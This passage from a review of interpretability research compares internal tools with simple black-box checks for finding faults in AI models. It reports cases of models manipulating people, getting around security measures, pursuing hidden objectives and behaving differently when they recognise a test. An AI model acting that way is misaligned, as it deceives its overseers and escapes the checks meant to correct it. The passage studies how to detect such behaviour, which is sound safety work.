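The descriptions therefore helped to find the cause of a known fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report whether a simpler search would have worked. Someone who saw Russian replies to English prompts might well have thought to look for similar pairs in the training data.

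OpenAI has used sparse autoencoders on models that misbehave in many ways after training on something narrow, such as insecure code. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the company's earlier method began by comparing a model before and after the problematic training and selecting the features that had changed most. In GPT-4o, OpenAI found a feature for what it called a "misaligned persona". The researchers already knew about the misbehaviour and its cause, so they were looking for the mechanism connecting the two. They also found it useful to simply read the reasoning that newer models write out, but this isn't possible for models that don't write any.

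Some tools search for faults on a larger scale. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a program that flagged training transcripts in which certain autoencoder features were unusually active. The program found episodes of manipulation and of getting around security measures. In another episode, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. This is closer to discovery than the other cases because nobody had to pick out the transcripts first. The notes don't mention a comparison with a program that uses only the text.

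Internal methods are most useful when a model's text shows no sign of a fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such a belief can't be checked directly, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. In earlier experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a direction for this kind of recognition made misbehaviour reappear, which suggests that recognising a test affects how the model behaves.

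*Would this change your answer?* notes that in most system card case studies, developers don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers generally can't tell how much the internal tools added. The paper, some of whose authors work at Anthropic, recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

### Whether higher levels did better

The table brings together the main tests, along with two faults from earlier sections that people found in models with built-in interpretability.

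| Fault or target | Type of interpretability | Simple alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds used to identify animals | Post-hoc attributions | Show the backgrounds alone | Confirmed |
| Wrong training labels | Post-hoc attributions | Look at the predictions | Missed |
| Unsuspected tag, stripes or blur | Attributions, TCAV, influential training pictures | Look at the predictions | Not reliably found |
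| Objective of pursuing judges' scores | Descriptions of activations | Agents with baseline tools | Found more effectively than with the alternative |
| Secret instruction or gender | Autoencoder features, logit lens | Force the start of the reply | Partly revealed, but the alternative did better |
| 14 hidden behaviours | Autoencoders, oracles, steering and others | Generate many varied prompts | Sometimes found, but the alternative did better |
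| Harmful intent in prompts | Autoencoder features | Linear probe | Detected, but the probe did better |
| Question marks in a dataset | Autoencoder features | Read the texts that activate a probe most | Found, but the alternative can give similar results |
| Replies in the wrong language | Descriptions of activations | Search the training data | Helped to find the cause of a known fault |
| Asthma treated as lowering risk | Readable rules and weights | Measure accuracy | Found; accuracy didn't reveal it |
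| Nested lists closed with too few brackets | Circuit in a sparse model | Test very long lists | Predicted, then confirmed |

Methods at a higher level of interpretability were not reliably better at finding faults. In AuditBench, all the internal methods gave the agent more access to the model than a black box does, but the best black-box tools beat them. Intervening on the model wasn't consistently better than observing it, either. One kind of steering was one of the two strongest internal methods, but steering towards honesty was harmful overall.

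The last two rows are the best evidence for the higher levels. People discovered the asthma rule by reading it, and Gao and colleagues predicted the bracket error from their understanding of a circuit. But both are individual successes, and nobody in these studies planted the same fault in a readable model and a black box and compared how soon people found it in each. The benchmarks for language models also left out the most detailed kinds of explanation, attribution graphs and circuits.
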